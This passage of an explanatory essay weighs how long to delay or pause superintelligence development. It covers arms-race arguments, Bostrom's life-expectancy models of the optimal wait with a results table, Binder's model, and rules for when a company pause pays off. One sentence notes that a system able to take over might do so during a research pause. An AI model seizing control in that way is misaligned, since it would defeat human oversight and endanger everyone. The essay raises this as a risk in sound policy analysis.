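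Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this reasoning with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds the AI and 60% when someone else does, Anthropic makes everyone less safe by stopping alone.

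That calculation assumes the others would carry on at the same speed. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models' answers and might steal American methods. This would reduce the disadvantage of an American slowdown but probably wouldn't allow a delay of many years.

### What delay costs people alive today

Waiting also has a drawback unrelated to competition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might be able to save most of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

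His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance $x$ of disaster, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if people gained only 20 years. The calculation also values life in strict proportion to its length, but Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

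People can also wait for the risk to fall. Suppose the risk starts at $p_0$ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate $k$, while people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ before superintelligence and $m_1$ after it. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or not at all if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, among others.

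| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

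These waits look too short, because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That produces the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it implies 200 million deaths a year, when the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Fewer people die because most are young and unlikely to die soon. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, putting the real death rate of about 0.8% a year into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be slightly shorter, since death rates will rise as today's population ages.

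If superintelligence ended all deaths immediately, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of humanity. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. Sixty-two million is close to the upper limit for deaths caused by a year's delay, because new treatments would take time to reach everyone and less capable AI might prevent some of the deaths in the meantime.

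The result also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't endorse this restriction all things considered. Counting future generations makes individual deaths during the wait matter less and extinction matter far more. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that something else destroys civilisation first. If those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years. If they amount to 0.3% a year, the best wait is about 19 years, when the launch risk is still nearly 3%. Binder was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational.

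Bostrom's model implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is a counterexample. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### When a pause would do most good

Pausing AI development still carries some risk, because existing AI systems can do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a rule for a company considering a pause: another month is worthwhile if the research done in it removes more future danger than the month adds. For example, if the future danger is 10% and a month's research reduces it by a twentieth, the month is worthwhile if keeping the present systems for that long adds less than half a percentage point of danger. The rule assumes that the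 company later follows the same path it would have followed without the pause. If it has much more computing power when it resumes, it may move faster and lose part of the benefit.

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful just after AI becomes capable enough to be transformative but before its developers deploy it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system rather than guess at it, and could use it to help with safety work. He expects safety work to progress rapidly for some weeks or months, well for about a year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

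The second half of this advice is more convincing than the first. Hurrying towards dangerous capabilities makes sense only if the developers can then stop, and a company with a lead of a few months can't pause alone for two years without losing that lead. A system that could take over might also do so while researchers were studying it during the pause.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, making progress more explosive when the pause ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent. He thinks a leading company that pauses by giving up part of its own lead avoids most of these problems, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week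 pause is of this kind. Competition keeps such a pause from becoming permanent, but it also keeps the pause short.
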